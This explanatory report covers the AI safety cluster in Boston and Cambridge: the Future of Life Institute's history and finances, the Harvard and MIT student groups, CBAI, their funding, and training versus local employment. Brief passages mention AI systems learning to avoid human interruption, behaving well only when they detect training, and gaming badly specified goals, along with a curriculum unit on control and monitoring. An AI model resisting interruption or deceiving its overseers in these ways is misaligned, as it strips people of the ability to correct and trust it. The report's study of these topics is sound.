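# AI safety work in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts

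## What the Boston and Cambridge cluster consists of

Greater Boston has a small group of institutions that work on AI safety or prepare people to work on it. They are the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014; a student group at Harvard and another at MIT; the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that supports both student groups and runs its own research placements; and several professors' research groups at MIT, Harvard and Northeastern University.

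AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. In *Our Mission*, the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard names three such harms: people using AI to design more potent chemical or biological weapons, societies delegating so many decisions to machines that humans can no longer steer events, and an AI system acting on goals it learned in training that conflict with human values. Alignment is the part of AI safety that addresses the last of these, by trying to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. This is hard because nobody writes such a system's behavior line by line. Developers train it on data and then have to test it or study its internal computations (interpretability) to find out what it has learned to do. Policy work covers questions such as how a regulator could audit a system for dangerous capabilities.

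Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem remains. In March 2026 the news site Transformer reported in *No, alignment isn't solved* that one researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Another, David Dalrymple, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Six months later Evan Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Cambridge Day. The Boston student groups are on the worried side. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* page introduces the group as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI."

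### The institutions and where they are

Much of the cluster is in Cambridge, along the roughly two miles between MIT, near Kendall Square, and Harvard Square. Northeastern is across the Charles River in Boston.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on AI policy and gives research grants, and it held its launch event at MIT, according to its *Our history* page. Its president, Max Tegmark, is an MIT professor and the faculty adviser of the student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), which admits members from other universities if they live in the Boston area. Its counterpart at Harvard, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), began as the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and has an office in Harvard Square. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has an office two minutes from the Harvard Square subway station and shares workspace with both student groups.

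The university research groups are more scattered. Those at MIT include Tegmark's group. Harvard's engineering school has the Insight + Interaction Lab. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society, directed students to the lab in an open-house handout that also introduced AISST. At Northeastern, David Bau of the Khoury College of Computer Sciences leads a group that works on interpretability.

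The main dates are these:

- May 2014: FLI starts, with its launch event at MIT.
- Spring 2022: Harvard students found HAIST. By March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported, it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship program.
- 2022: MIT students found MAIA.
- Late 2022: Four organizers set up CBAI to support the two student groups and run training of its own.
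- 2025: CBAI runs its first research fellowship, over the summer.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the student groups, changes its name to Coefficient Giving.
- February to April 2026: CBAI runs a spring research fellowship in Harvard Square, and advertises another for the summer.
- September 2026: Anthropic leases 24,000 square feet at One Kendall Square. Banker & Tradesman, a Boston real estate newspaper, calls it the company's first dedicated office in Cambridge.

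The second entry came eight years after the first, and then three organizations appeared within a single year. The Harvard group was founded shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so public excitement about chatbots cannot explain its founding, though it may well have helped the group grow. The university research groups have no comparable starting dates, since a professor can start working on safety without renaming the lab.

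### Training and employment

A city can train many researchers through reading groups, fellowships and degrees but have few lasting paid research jobs. A visitor could easily miss the difference, because trainees also work at desks, receive some money and write papers.

The word "fellowship" causes much of the confusion because it refers to two different things. An introductory fellowship is a reading group for newcomers, not a job. MIT AI Alignment's (MAIA's) lasts eight weeks, with dinner at the meetings and no work between them, according to the group's *Get Involved* page. At two hours a week, that is sixteen hours in total.

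Research fellowships resemble jobs, but they belong on the training side because they end on a fixed date. For the spring of 2026 CBAI offered up to 15 people a full-time place for ten weeks, with a stipend of $8,000, housing, weekday meals and up to $10,000 of computing, according to its call for applicants, *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. Each fellow got one or two hours a week with a mentor from a university, a company or a policy institute. Fellows do research, and some of the first cohort had papers accepted at major machine learning conferences. About half of that cohort received money to continue for one to four months, so even a fellow with the longest extension would be looking for something else after roughly half a year.

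A PhD place belongs there too, because its purpose is a degree and the funding stops around the time the student gets it. This is true even though the university usually pays the student a stipend and the student does original research for five years or more, which is longer than many people stay in a job.

Postdocs are hard to classify. A postdoc has a doctorate, draws a salary, and may do the same work as a permanent scientist, but the contract typically runs for only a few years, and the postdoc then has to find another post, possibly in another city. If the test is whether a post lasts, a postdoc counts as training. A reasonable objection is that a researcher at a startup with a year's cash has no more security. However, counting PhD students and postdocs as employees will overstate employment in any city with large research universities, and in Boston more than most. The safest course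 is to count postdocs separately. Professors, staff scientists, and researchers on open-ended contracts at a nonprofit or a company are plainly employed.

Some lasting jobs in AI safety involve no research, so a count of safety researchers in Cambridge leaves out some people with careers in the field there. In 2026, for example, CBAI advertised for a *Workshops and Events Lead* at $80,000 to $100,000 a year, with health insurance and a retirement plan, and told applicants that this was not a research role.

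The same care applies to AI companies. Anthropic had about 50 people in Cambridge when it signed the lease for its new office, which has room for 120. Neither Cambridge Day nor Banker & Tradesman reports how many of them work on safety. In her statement on the lease, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, talked about life scientists who use the company's products, which suggests that at least part of the office does other work.

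### Who pays, and through whom

The student groups mostly do field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and training them rather than doing the research. This includes reading groups, bootcamps, weekend workshops and free dinners. Any results appear years later in the participants' careers. To a funder who wants more safety research, it would hardly matter whether a student who started in Harvard Square ends up working there or in California.

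The main funder of the Boston student groups is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced its new name, it said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, across causes that range from malaria to housing policy (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has funded AI safety since 2015 and credits itself with having "jumpstarted the field." Money for AI safety was therefore available for seven years before students in Cambridge organized to use it.

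Open Philanthropy's labels for its Boston grants show that they were meant to build the field. It gave $387,741 for outreach and educational programs in a grant titled *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building*. It also gave $1,170,000 toward the operating costs of AISST and MAIA, under a program called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

Both grants went to CBAI, even where the money was for the students, because of fiscal sponsorship. A student club usually has no legal existence of its own, which makes it difficult for the club to accept a foundation grant, sign a lease or employ anyone. A fiscal sponsor is a registered nonprofit that receives the money and handles the administration for the club. CBAI describes itself as the fiscal sponsor of the Harvard and MIT teams in its profile on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. For example,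 Open Philanthropy recommended $151,678 to CBAI to lease office space for HAIST, the Harvard group, which gave the students a place to meet.

The grant directory Grantable lists the arrangement as "Model A" sponsorship, which usually means that the sponsor takes the project in as part of its own organization, rather than only passing funds to a separate body as in looser models. A directory entry is weak evidence of a legal arrangement, but MAIA's description of CBAI as its "parent organization" is consistent with it. MAIA is also a recognized MIT student group, so it is partly accountable to both CBAI and MIT. CBAI's grants already include much of the student groups' money, so adding the two together to estimate the cluster's cost would count that money twice.

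### The question

Did Boston train many AI safety researchers and employ few of them, and if so, why?

Local organizers saw something similar early on. CBAI's founding announcement listed internships and jobs among the things the area's alignment community could improve, along with office space, advanced programs, research and community events. CBAI was recruiting and was about to build some of those things, so it had a motive to stress the gaps. A workshop that AISST and MAIA held in April 2025 points the same way. CAIAC, a visiting student group, recorded six speakers. One, Bau, came from a Boston institution, and the others came from the University of Texas at Austin, OpenAI, Anthropic, and the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. This is also weak evidence, since organizers naturally use a weekend workshop to bring in people whom students cannot normally meet.

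How many safety researchers Boston has trained depends on what counts as training. The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard (AISST) says it has received over a hundred applications a semester for its technical introductory fellowship and accepted about half, and MIT AI Alignment claims more than 300 active members. Someone who spent sixteen hours in a reading group and then went into finance is not a safety researcher trained in Boston. A member of the same group who joined a safety team at Anthropic might be, but Harvard and MIT admit a good number of students who would have found the field without help, so it is harder to establish what the groups added than where their members went.

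The AI safety field is small, so Boston could have few safety researchers and still have more than most other cities. It is more informative to compare Boston's share of the people who trained in the field with its share of the jobs. If there is a gap, a general lack of technical work is unlikely to explain it, since the area has 269,000 tech workers, according to the job site Built In Boston, which cites a 2024 survey by the trade association CompTIA.

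## The Future of Life Institute, founded in Boston in 2014

FLI began as a group of volunteers who met around Boston to discuss how new technologies might go badly wrong. Ten years later it was issuing announcements from Campbell, California, next to San Jose. It had very few paid staff in Boston to move, so most of this history is about where it hired people once it had the money.

### The founders and their volunteers

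Three of the five founders worked or studied in Greater Boston when FLI started. Max Tegmark was a physics professor at MIT. His wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, was at Boston University, and Viktoriya Krakovna was taking a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. The other two founders were Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gave money to several organizations that study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

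The founders wanted a hub on the US East Coast for people who cared about that risk. At first FLI consisted largely of brainstorming meetings. Local scientists came, and so did rationalists, members of a mostly online movement that tries to improve human reasoning and that took up the dangers of AI early. They proposed and discussed projects, then met in smaller groups to work on particular ones. Early ideas included improving Wikipedia's articles on existential risk and bringing AI researchers together to produce safety guidelines. Boston suited this way of working because the founders could ask people at Harvard and MIT to come. Local members of the advisory board also attended. The board's famous members from farther away included the physicist Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley.

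For years, people with other jobs did much of the institute's work. Richard Mallah went to nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops in 2015 while working full time for a software company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). In 2016, David Stanley, a postdoc in computational neuroscience at Boston University, oversaw volunteers who put in more than 300 hours. FLI raised $201,329 in 2014 and spent only $22,410, according to the tax filings in *Future Of Life Institute*, an entry in ProPublica's nonprofit database.

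FLI launched publicly with a panel discussion in an MIT lecture hall on the evening of May 24, 2014, moderated by the actor Alan Alda. Four of the five speakers worked at Harvard or MIT: the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, the physicist Frank Wilczek, and Andrew McAfee, who studies the economic effects of digital technology (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). Wilczek spoke about near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn, the fifth speaker, discussed the long-term prospects of AI. Church and Wu covered synthetic biology and personal genetics. FLI's scope was therefore broader than AI safety from the start, and toward the end of 2015 it also began to explore ways of reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war.

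### Outreach instead of research

Three older organizations worked on existential risk, and FLI's founders kept in touch with all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did technical research on how to give an advanced AI system goals that would be safe for humans. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford, combined technical AI safety with biotechnology safety and broader questions of strategy, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge in England, shared a founder, Tallinn, with FLI. A week after FLI's launch, CSER welcomed it in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014).

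In mid-2014 MIRI published a plan to concentrate on technical research and leave public outreach and strategic research to FHI, CSER and FLI. FLI took on the most outreach of the three. Its founders thought they were well placed for it because they had many volunteers and good university connections.

One early sympathizer complained that FLI would promote other organizations' conclusions without doing any research to test them. This critic thought that four groups with close ties should argue among themselves, and that outsiders who looked at MIRI's ideas afresh would be unlikely to agree with all of them. Another sympathizer suggested that FLI could pursue technical approaches that MIRI had passed over in choosing a narrow path. FLI partly addressed this second point a year later, when it began funding many kinds of research by other people, but it did not build its own research staff.

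The choice mattered for employment in Boston because an organization devoted to outreach could operate without paid staff for much longer than a laboratory could. Volunteers can organize a panel or translate a web page in the evenings, but few people can do years of technical research that way.

### Puerto Rico and Elon Musk's $10 million

FLI's first big event was a conference in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 5, 2015. The 79 attendees included AI developers from universities and companies, as well as experts in economics, law and ethics. Tallinn paid for the whole conference.

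It led to an open letter, a companion document setting out research priorities, and a $10 million pledge for research from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The letter, published by the participants and FLI, called for research to keep AI beneficial, and more than 8,600 people eventually signed it. Musk said at the time that he was acting because so many leading AI researchers thought safety was important.

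To distribute the promised money, FLI issued a call for proposals in the first half of 2015 and planned to award about $6 million. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and 16 reviewers judged their proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which allowed FLI to fund more of them. On July 1, FLI named 37 winners, who would receive about $7 million in total. Most of the projects were to start by September and could run for up to three years.

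This made FLI a funder as well as a convener, though it still had hardly any payroll. FLI's annual report lists $2.9 million in spending for 2015, 89% of it on research grants, while its tax filing for the year lists $1.7 million in expenses. The difference may be money that went straight to researchers from a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity makes grants at a donor's suggestion. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation managed that fund for FLI, so part of FLI's grantmaking operation was already in California.

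### How much of the first round went to Boston

About 3% of the recommended grant money was for a project led from Greater Boston. The annual report names the lead investigator and recommended amount for each of the 37 grants, which total $6,704,830. The only lead investigator in Greater Boston was David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, with $200,000. Nobody at MIT, Tegmark's university, led a winning project.

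| Lead investigator's location | Grants | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 4 | $1,971,882 | 29% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 10 | $1,574,135 | 23% |
| Pittsburgh (Carnegie Mellon) | 2 | $400,000 | 6% |
| Greater Boston | 1 | $200,000 | 3% |
| Elsewhere | 20 | $2,558,813 | 38% |

Oxford comes first because of a single $1.5 million award to Nick Bostrom, the head of FHI, for a center to study AI policy. Oxford was to share the center with Cambridge in England, so some of the money may have gone there. Even without that award, Boston's share would be only about 4%.

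Parkes's grant is about 3% of the program's total, whether that is the $7.1 million FLI reported at the time or the $6.5 million given in a later summary, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. A more serious problem is that the list names only the 37 lead investigators. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, is not on it, but the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) mentions him in its account of the grantees' work. He may have been a partner in someone else's project, in which case some money reached Harvard indirectly. Even a second grant the size of Parkes's would have brought Boston's share to only about 6%.

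Parkes's project used mechanism design, a branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result for the group. For example, some auction rules ensure that nobody gains by misstating what an item is worth to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Mechanism Design for AI Architectures* explains how he meant to extend this to large numbers of AI systems with different owners. He proposed to start with two problems: how several systems should choose which experiments to run while keeping private information private, and how they should plan, or learn by trial and error, in a changing environment.

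Grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers by the end of 2016. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, came out of Bostrom's grant and was covered in newspapers. A system that learns from rewards may treat human interruptions as part of its task, and so learn to avoid them. Armstrong and Orseau worked out how to make the system ignore the interruptions when it learns.

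The list of winners does not show whether other Boston researchers applied and lost or never applied, so the 3% does not establish that the city had few people able to do such research. The list does show that FLI did not favor its home town. Volunteers in Boston, mostly unpaid, had arranged for several million dollars of research in Oxford, Berkeley, Stanford and other places. A second round in 2018 used the rest of Musk's donation and focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people at most mental work, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018).

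### A very large gift and a small payroll

FLI was still local in many ways in 2016. A year earlier, Tegmark had given talks to the effective altruism groups at Harvard and MIT, whose members try to find ways to do the most good, according to FLI's review of 2015. In April 2016, FLI held a conference on nuclear weapons at MIT with more than 200 people. The mayor of Cambridge, Denise Simmons, announced there that the city council had voted unanimously to withdraw its $1 billion pension fund from companies that make nuclear weapons, with FLI's help. FLI always held its AI conferences elsewhere. About 160 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in January 2017, and the 2019 conference was in Puerto Rico again.

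FLI reported no salaries in its tax filings until 2021, although its 2016 annual report mentions a very small group of full-time employees. Perhaps they were contractors, or another organization employed them.

Then Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI a huge amount of cryptocurrency. The table uses tax filings from ProPublica, and its "pay" figures combine executive compensation with other salaries and wages.

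| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.2 million | $0.02 million | none |
| 2016 | $3.3 million | $2.7 million | none |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | none |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $0.2 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $2.1 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $2.6 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $2.8 million |

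FLI lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, and its investments lost another $150.8 million in 2022. It also gave $372.7 million to other charities that year and finished it with $11.6 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*. These accounts give only a total for the grants, so they do not show how much, if any, went to organizations in Boston.

In 2021 and 2022, FLI could have afforded a research institute in Boston or anywhere else. At $200,000 a year for each researcher, $372.7 million would have paid for a hundred people for more than 18 years. Some of the charities that received the money may well have hired researchers, but FLI itself did not create a laboratory. It had decided at the outset to be a different kind of organization.

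The first salaries in FLI's filings, for 2021, went to Aguirre and to a director of US and international policy. By 2024 its best-paid people were Aguirre, as executive director, and the directors of operations, communications, policy, US policy and a program on the benefits of future technology. None of these titles is for a research post, though some policy work counts as AI safety research and FLI's staff may do some of it.

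### Where FLI is now

In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, its July 2015 press release about the first grants, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described itself as "Boston-based." When it announced a set of small grants in July 2024, it gave Campbell, California, as the place of issue (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The nonprofit directory Cause IQ also lists a Campbell address for the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organization that dates from 2022 and has no full-time employees.

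A dateline and a suite number do not prove that many people work in Campbell. FLI's balance sheet for 2023, unlike the one for 2022, includes a lease liability of about $122,000, of which $52,000 was due within a year. If the lease was for office space, the office was probably small, and many of the staff must have worked from home or in other cities. In a note under Tegmark's account of the launch, FLI now reports more than 35 full-time staff across the US and Europe, up from more than 20 in an older version. Neither version lists staff by city, so the number in Boston could be zero or several.

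FLI has not announced when it left Boston. It most likely left in 2021 or 2022, when it began paying people regularly and Aguirre became its executive director. Campbell is across the Santa Cruz Mountains from his university, so FLI may have moved its address there because of him, although this is a guess. Before the move, FLI was a Boston organization mainly because its volunteers lived there.

FLI's work had been moving away from Boston for longer. It wrote to the European Commission about AI regulation in 2020, and Tegmark testified to the European Parliament in 2022. In March 2023 FLI published its best-known open letter, which called for a pause in training AI systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It has filed its accounts with the German parliament's register of lobbyists. In 2026 it agreed to work with Florida's state agencies on harm from AI companion apps, and in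 September it co-sponsored a forum in New York on autonomous weapons. It still gives grants, as its *2025 Grants* records, but its policy work gives it more reason to hire in Washington or Brussels than in Cambridge.

### The founders' later careers

All five founders were still board members or officers in the 2024 filing. Their most recent posts on record are below. The information for Krakovna, Chita-Tegmark and Aguirre comes partly from an encyclopedia entry that Longterm Wiki copied and that may be out of date.

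- Tegmark is still at MIT and still president of FLI.
- Chita-Tegmark went from Boston University to a postdoc at Tufts University, just north of Cambridge.
- Krakovna became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the AI company with headquarters in London.
- Aguirre is a physicist at Santa Cruz and FLI's executive director, at a salary of $474,839 in 2024.
- Tallinn has remained a donor and an unpaid director, and gave the opening speech at a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024.

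Two of the three founders who were in Boston in 2014 therefore appear to have stayed. The third, Krakovna, earned a doctorate at Harvard and then took a research job at a company abroad. Of the three, her career is the most relevant to whether Boston trains safety researchers for other places, but one career is far too little to establish a pattern, and she did not leave for San Francisco.

Tegmark, who works in Cambridge, is FLI's main remaining tie to Boston. FLI paid him $466,421 in 2022. The filings list no pay from FLI itself for 2023 or 2024, but they list pay from related organizations of $409,755 in 2023 and $457,840 in 2024.

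FLI started with volunteers in Boston but seems to have put most of its paid jobs elsewhere. This does not seem to have taken research jobs away from the city, because FLI had none there. In Boston it relied on speakers, volunteers and a lecture hall, which did not require paid staff. By the time it could pay salaries, its executive director was in California and its audience was governments, so it could hire wherever suited them.

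## The student groups at Harvard and MIT

Students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in the spring of 2022. They wanted their members to make careers in AI safety, whereas FLI had asked its Boston volunteers for a few evenings. Students started MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) the same year, and by the autumn the two groups were running most of their programs together. Their organizers wrote down what they did so that students at other universities could copy it. They listed their mistakes as well as their successes, although nobody outside the groups seems to have checked their numbers.

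### How HAIST began

Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack founded HAIST as undergraduates, according to *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a 2023 article by Scott and Wall-Feng in The Harvard Crimson's magazine. Davies told the Crimson that he had been doing machine learning research when he came across arguments that more powerful AI systems might be dangerous. He wanted to create the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested in the subject.

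When the founders started HAIST, Harvard students had just spent a full semester on outreach about existential risk. They had run reading groups, held weekly dinners and handed out copies of *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten. The organizers therefore already knew who was interested in AI. They emailed those people individually, followed up with each of them, and got nearly all of them to join. That success rate is weak evidence of how an average Harvard student would have responded. The founders gave the earlier outreach much of the credit. One reader of their account asked how HAIST would have gone without it, which is hard to know.

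The requirement for joining was roughly "considering career in alignment." The founders did not require any particular knowledge, so members varied a lot in how much they knew. The founders thought this mattered less than everyone taking the subject seriously, and they advised other groups to use a similar filter even if it left them with only five people.

HAIST met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, with dinner. Members spent about half of each meeting reading the same material in silence, often on paper, and then discussed it. Nobody had to read anything beforehand, so everyone was ready for the discussion, and an organizer could prepare a meeting by choosing a few good texts. Members read overviews of the field and work on the internal computations of transformers, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. They also read about "eliciting latent knowledge," the problem of getting an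 AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would look better to the people training it.

The founders thought the choice of texts probably mattered less than having everyone in one room, but they doubted the format would have worked without a few core members who knew the field well enough to choose them. They considered guest lectures optional and valued them mainly for showing newcomers that people did this work for a living. An organizer also paid close attention to small things, messaging most members before most meetings, booking a fancy room, and making sure the food was good.

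After three months HAIST had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. The founders had admitted people on that basis, so this shows that members stayed interested but doesn't show that HAIST persuaded them.

### Why the founders led with technical problems

HAIST devoted much of its website and meetings to research and little to human extinction. The founders wanted students to see alignment as an important problem and also one of the most interesting. Harvard already had groups for people who cared about existential risk or effective altruism, and a group about a technical problem could also attract students with other motives. Reading and doing research would give members skills and credibility for technical jobs. The founders also thought that people would be in better spirits working on a frightening problem than only talking about it.

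The organizers later said that this approach had worked well, but they did not try a different message on similar students. Gabriel Mukobi tried one at Stanford. His email to student mailing lists said that AI could bring a world without disease and poverty, or else human extinction, according to a Washington Post article by Nitasha Tiku, which the Anchorage Daily News ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). About 100 students had completed his group's discussions by July 2023. The comparison is rough because Stanford gave course credit for the seminar, but talk of extinction evidently did not stop students from taking part.

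HAIST's founders admitted from the start that recruiting people through the technical side has a drawback. A student who learns to train neural networks for safety work can use the same skills to make AI systems more powerful. HAIST might introduce students to AI who would go on to help build harmful systems, and so speed up the technology that worried the founders. They also thought that making Harvard students more aware of artificial general intelligence could have effects they had not foreseen. Their main precaution was to offer engineering training only to students who had taken an introductory course, or already knew the material, and had therefore spent some time on the risks.

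### Autumn 2022

HAIST and MAIA grew from a single group of about 15 people into two large organizations in three months, organizers of both groups reported that December in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. The organizers had planned to focus on engineering skills and research, but far more good applicants than they expected signed up for the introductory fellowship, which became the semester's main activity.

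Sam Marks adapted the fellowship from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course by OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo. The original had seven 90-minute meetings, with reading at home. The Boston version had ten two-hour meetings, with dinner, and participants did all the reading during the meetings, as HAIST's members had in the spring. This nearly doubled the meeting time, from 10.5 hours to 20, but the organizers thought people understood the reading better and had better discussions.

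More than 230 people applied. The organizers enrolled about 130 of them in 13 groups, and about 60 of those enrolled, just under half, were still attending near the end of the semester.

The organizers blamed some of the dropouts on the order of the readings. Many participants liked the recent interpretability research best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had dropped out. A reader from another university wondered whether groups of ten were too large.

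Some of the departures may have been useful, however. In the discussion under the update, one organizer wrote that any course on AI attracts people who are excited about the technology and do not care much about safety. If the course begins with several weeks on safety, those people can drop out before they learn much that would help them build more powerful systems. This is hard to combine with the plan to bring the technical material forward, because starting interpretability earlier would probably keep more students, including some who care little about safety.

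The two policy reading groups kept 14 of their 15 participants, but they were much smaller and may have attracted mostly people who already cared about AI policy.

The groups had an advantage that most universities could not copy. All but one of the reading group leaders had done research on the topic they taught. Most were PhD students, and some were full-time researchers. A student who had just started a group at the University of Southern California wrote that nobody there had that kind of experience. One of the Boston organizers advised the student to teach machine learning skills instead of starting a research program, because badly supervised projects might put people off the field. Boston's many doctoral students helped with training, even if few of them would later find jobs in the city.

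More than a dozen organizers each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several gave them most of their time. Three Harvard students, including Davies, held paid organizer fellowships from Open Philanthropy that autumn. Davies told Scott and Wall-Feng that he thought of the money as an hourly wage, since he had quit other jobs to build HAIST.

### Research fellows, retreats and offices

The groups also ran a program called the Research Fellows, which matched 20 students with mentors for research projects. It started in late October, and most of the students did not get much research done before the semester ended. One organizer guessed that there were six to ten projects, with up to three students on each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organizer thought the students mostly learned skills, and had told them that some of the projects probably would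 not help with alignment at all. The exceptions were a few projects in which a student assisted a mentor who was already working on the project full time.

Two weekend retreats drew 85 different people in total, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy. Several people at each retreat said afterwards that they were much more likely to work on alignment or in a related field, and the organizers considered the retreats unusually effective for this reason. People who have just spent a weekend among enthusiasts may well overestimate how long their interest will last, and it would take a survey some years later to find out how many went on to do this work.

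HAIST opened an office in Harvard Square that semester and held almost all its meetings there. Members also worked and met people there, and a weekly social let newcomers talk to experienced researchers. Davies described the place to Scott and Wall-Feng as "pretty research-y," with people often standing at whiteboards.

MAIA had no office, and its programs lost considerably more people than Harvard's. The organizers were still trying to work out why. They suggested four reasons:

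- MAIA had nowhere of its own to meet, so its sessions moved around MIT's classrooms.
- Its programs started later in the semester.
- Fewer groups of friends joined together.
- MIT students seemed to dislike reading groups.

MAIA had also neglected the students who were already committed. It did not hold advanced meetings for them until late in the term, so they never became as close as HAIST's members did. Because these differences coincided and the organizers did not publish separate attendance figures for the two universities, nobody can tell how much the office mattered. The organizers planned to open one for MAIA in February 2023. MAIA now has an office for its introductory fellowship, which is still a reading group despite any objections MIT students had to the format.

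### What the groups teach now

HAIST became the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) between March 2023, when the Crimson still used the old name, and March 2024, when Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning*, a profile of the student chess player Naomi Bashkansky, called her a member of AISST. The group's founders set out to recruit undergraduates for technical work, and it now also runs a policy program of similar size.

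AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* lasts eight weeks. It has attracted over 100 applicants, and AISST accepted about half of them. Participants have come from Harvard's law, business and public policy schools and from PhD programs in the sciences. They discuss whether legal liability could make AI companies more careful, how well American limits on chip exports have worked, and whether it would be safer to pause AI development, let the United States dominate it, or share control among countries. MAIA sends its students to this fellowship instead of running its own. BASIS, a student group elsewhere, based its autumn 2025 policy syllabus on AISST's. In the 2024–25 academic year, AISST also held a series of talks on AI governance with the Berkman Klein Center's *Student Leaders In AI* program.

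AISST's technical fellowship also lasts eight weeks. In the summer of 2025, the group advertised it in *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* with a list of established research problems, including eliciting latent knowledge. Its description for the spring of 2026 focuses more on current language models: how developers train them, how the training can go wrong, and how well safety plans for more capable systems work on current ones. Applicants should know the basics of machine learning. The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard claims over a hundred applicants a semester on a page that lists only four past rounds of this fellowship, the last in the autumn of 2023, so that number may be several years old.

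MAIA's fellowship has no prerequisites. The curriculum for the spring of 2026, in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, begins with a self-paced introduction to machine learning. The weekly topics are then:

1. How fast AI is improving, and why.
2. Outer alignment, or whether the goal that developers give a system matches what they want. A system may find a way to score well without doing the intended task.
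3. Inner alignment, or whether the system has really learned the goal it was given. It might behave well in training only because it can tell that it is in training.
4. Ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, and a gradual loss of human influence.
5. Control, which means limiting and monitoring a system so that it cannot do much harm even if its goals are wrong, and methods for supervising systems that are better than their supervisors at the task.
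6. Interpretability, and tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies.
7. Law and policy.
8. Research methods and careers.

The organizers complained in 2022 that interpretability came too late, but MAIA still doesn't cover it until the sixth of eight meetings. Other material that participants liked that year, on systems that exploit badly specified goals or learn the wrong ones, now comes in the second and third meetings.

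In the autumn and spring, about ten fellows meet with two facilitators. These groups are as large as they were in 2022 but have more facilitators. A summer version runs online with about six fellows in each group. MAIA also runs machine learning bootcamps with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI).

### How many members there are

Counts of the groups' members vary a good deal, mostly because they measure different things.

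| Date | Group | Members | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | HAIST | about 15 | organizers |
| March 2023 | HAIST | 35, including MIT students | The Harvard Crimson |
| 2025 | AISST | about 95 | AISST |
| October 2026 | MAIA | 127 | MIT's club register |
| October 2026 | MAIA | more than 300 "active members" | MAIA |

Members of both groups have usually finished an introductory fellowship. AISST says it has "a high bar" and expects members to stay engaged. Its members get 24-hour office access, weekly research discussions, and talks. Past guests have included the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. MAIA offers much the same, plus computing resources for research. Its application takes about an hour, and the executive board decides each case.

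AISST's 95 members, who came from the college and five of Harvard's graduate schools, are therefore quite a select group. The size of MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) is harder to judge. On its website, MAIA claims more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people in its online chat, but the university's register of student clubs lists 127 members and three officers. The register may omit MAIA's members from outside MIT, and MIT students can take part without signing up there. It might also include people who joined once and never came back. Still, a group that reviews every application individually would struggle to keep up with 300 members in the strict sense. The larger number probably includes people who come to events or take the fellowship, so 127 seems the safer figure for a comparison with AISST.

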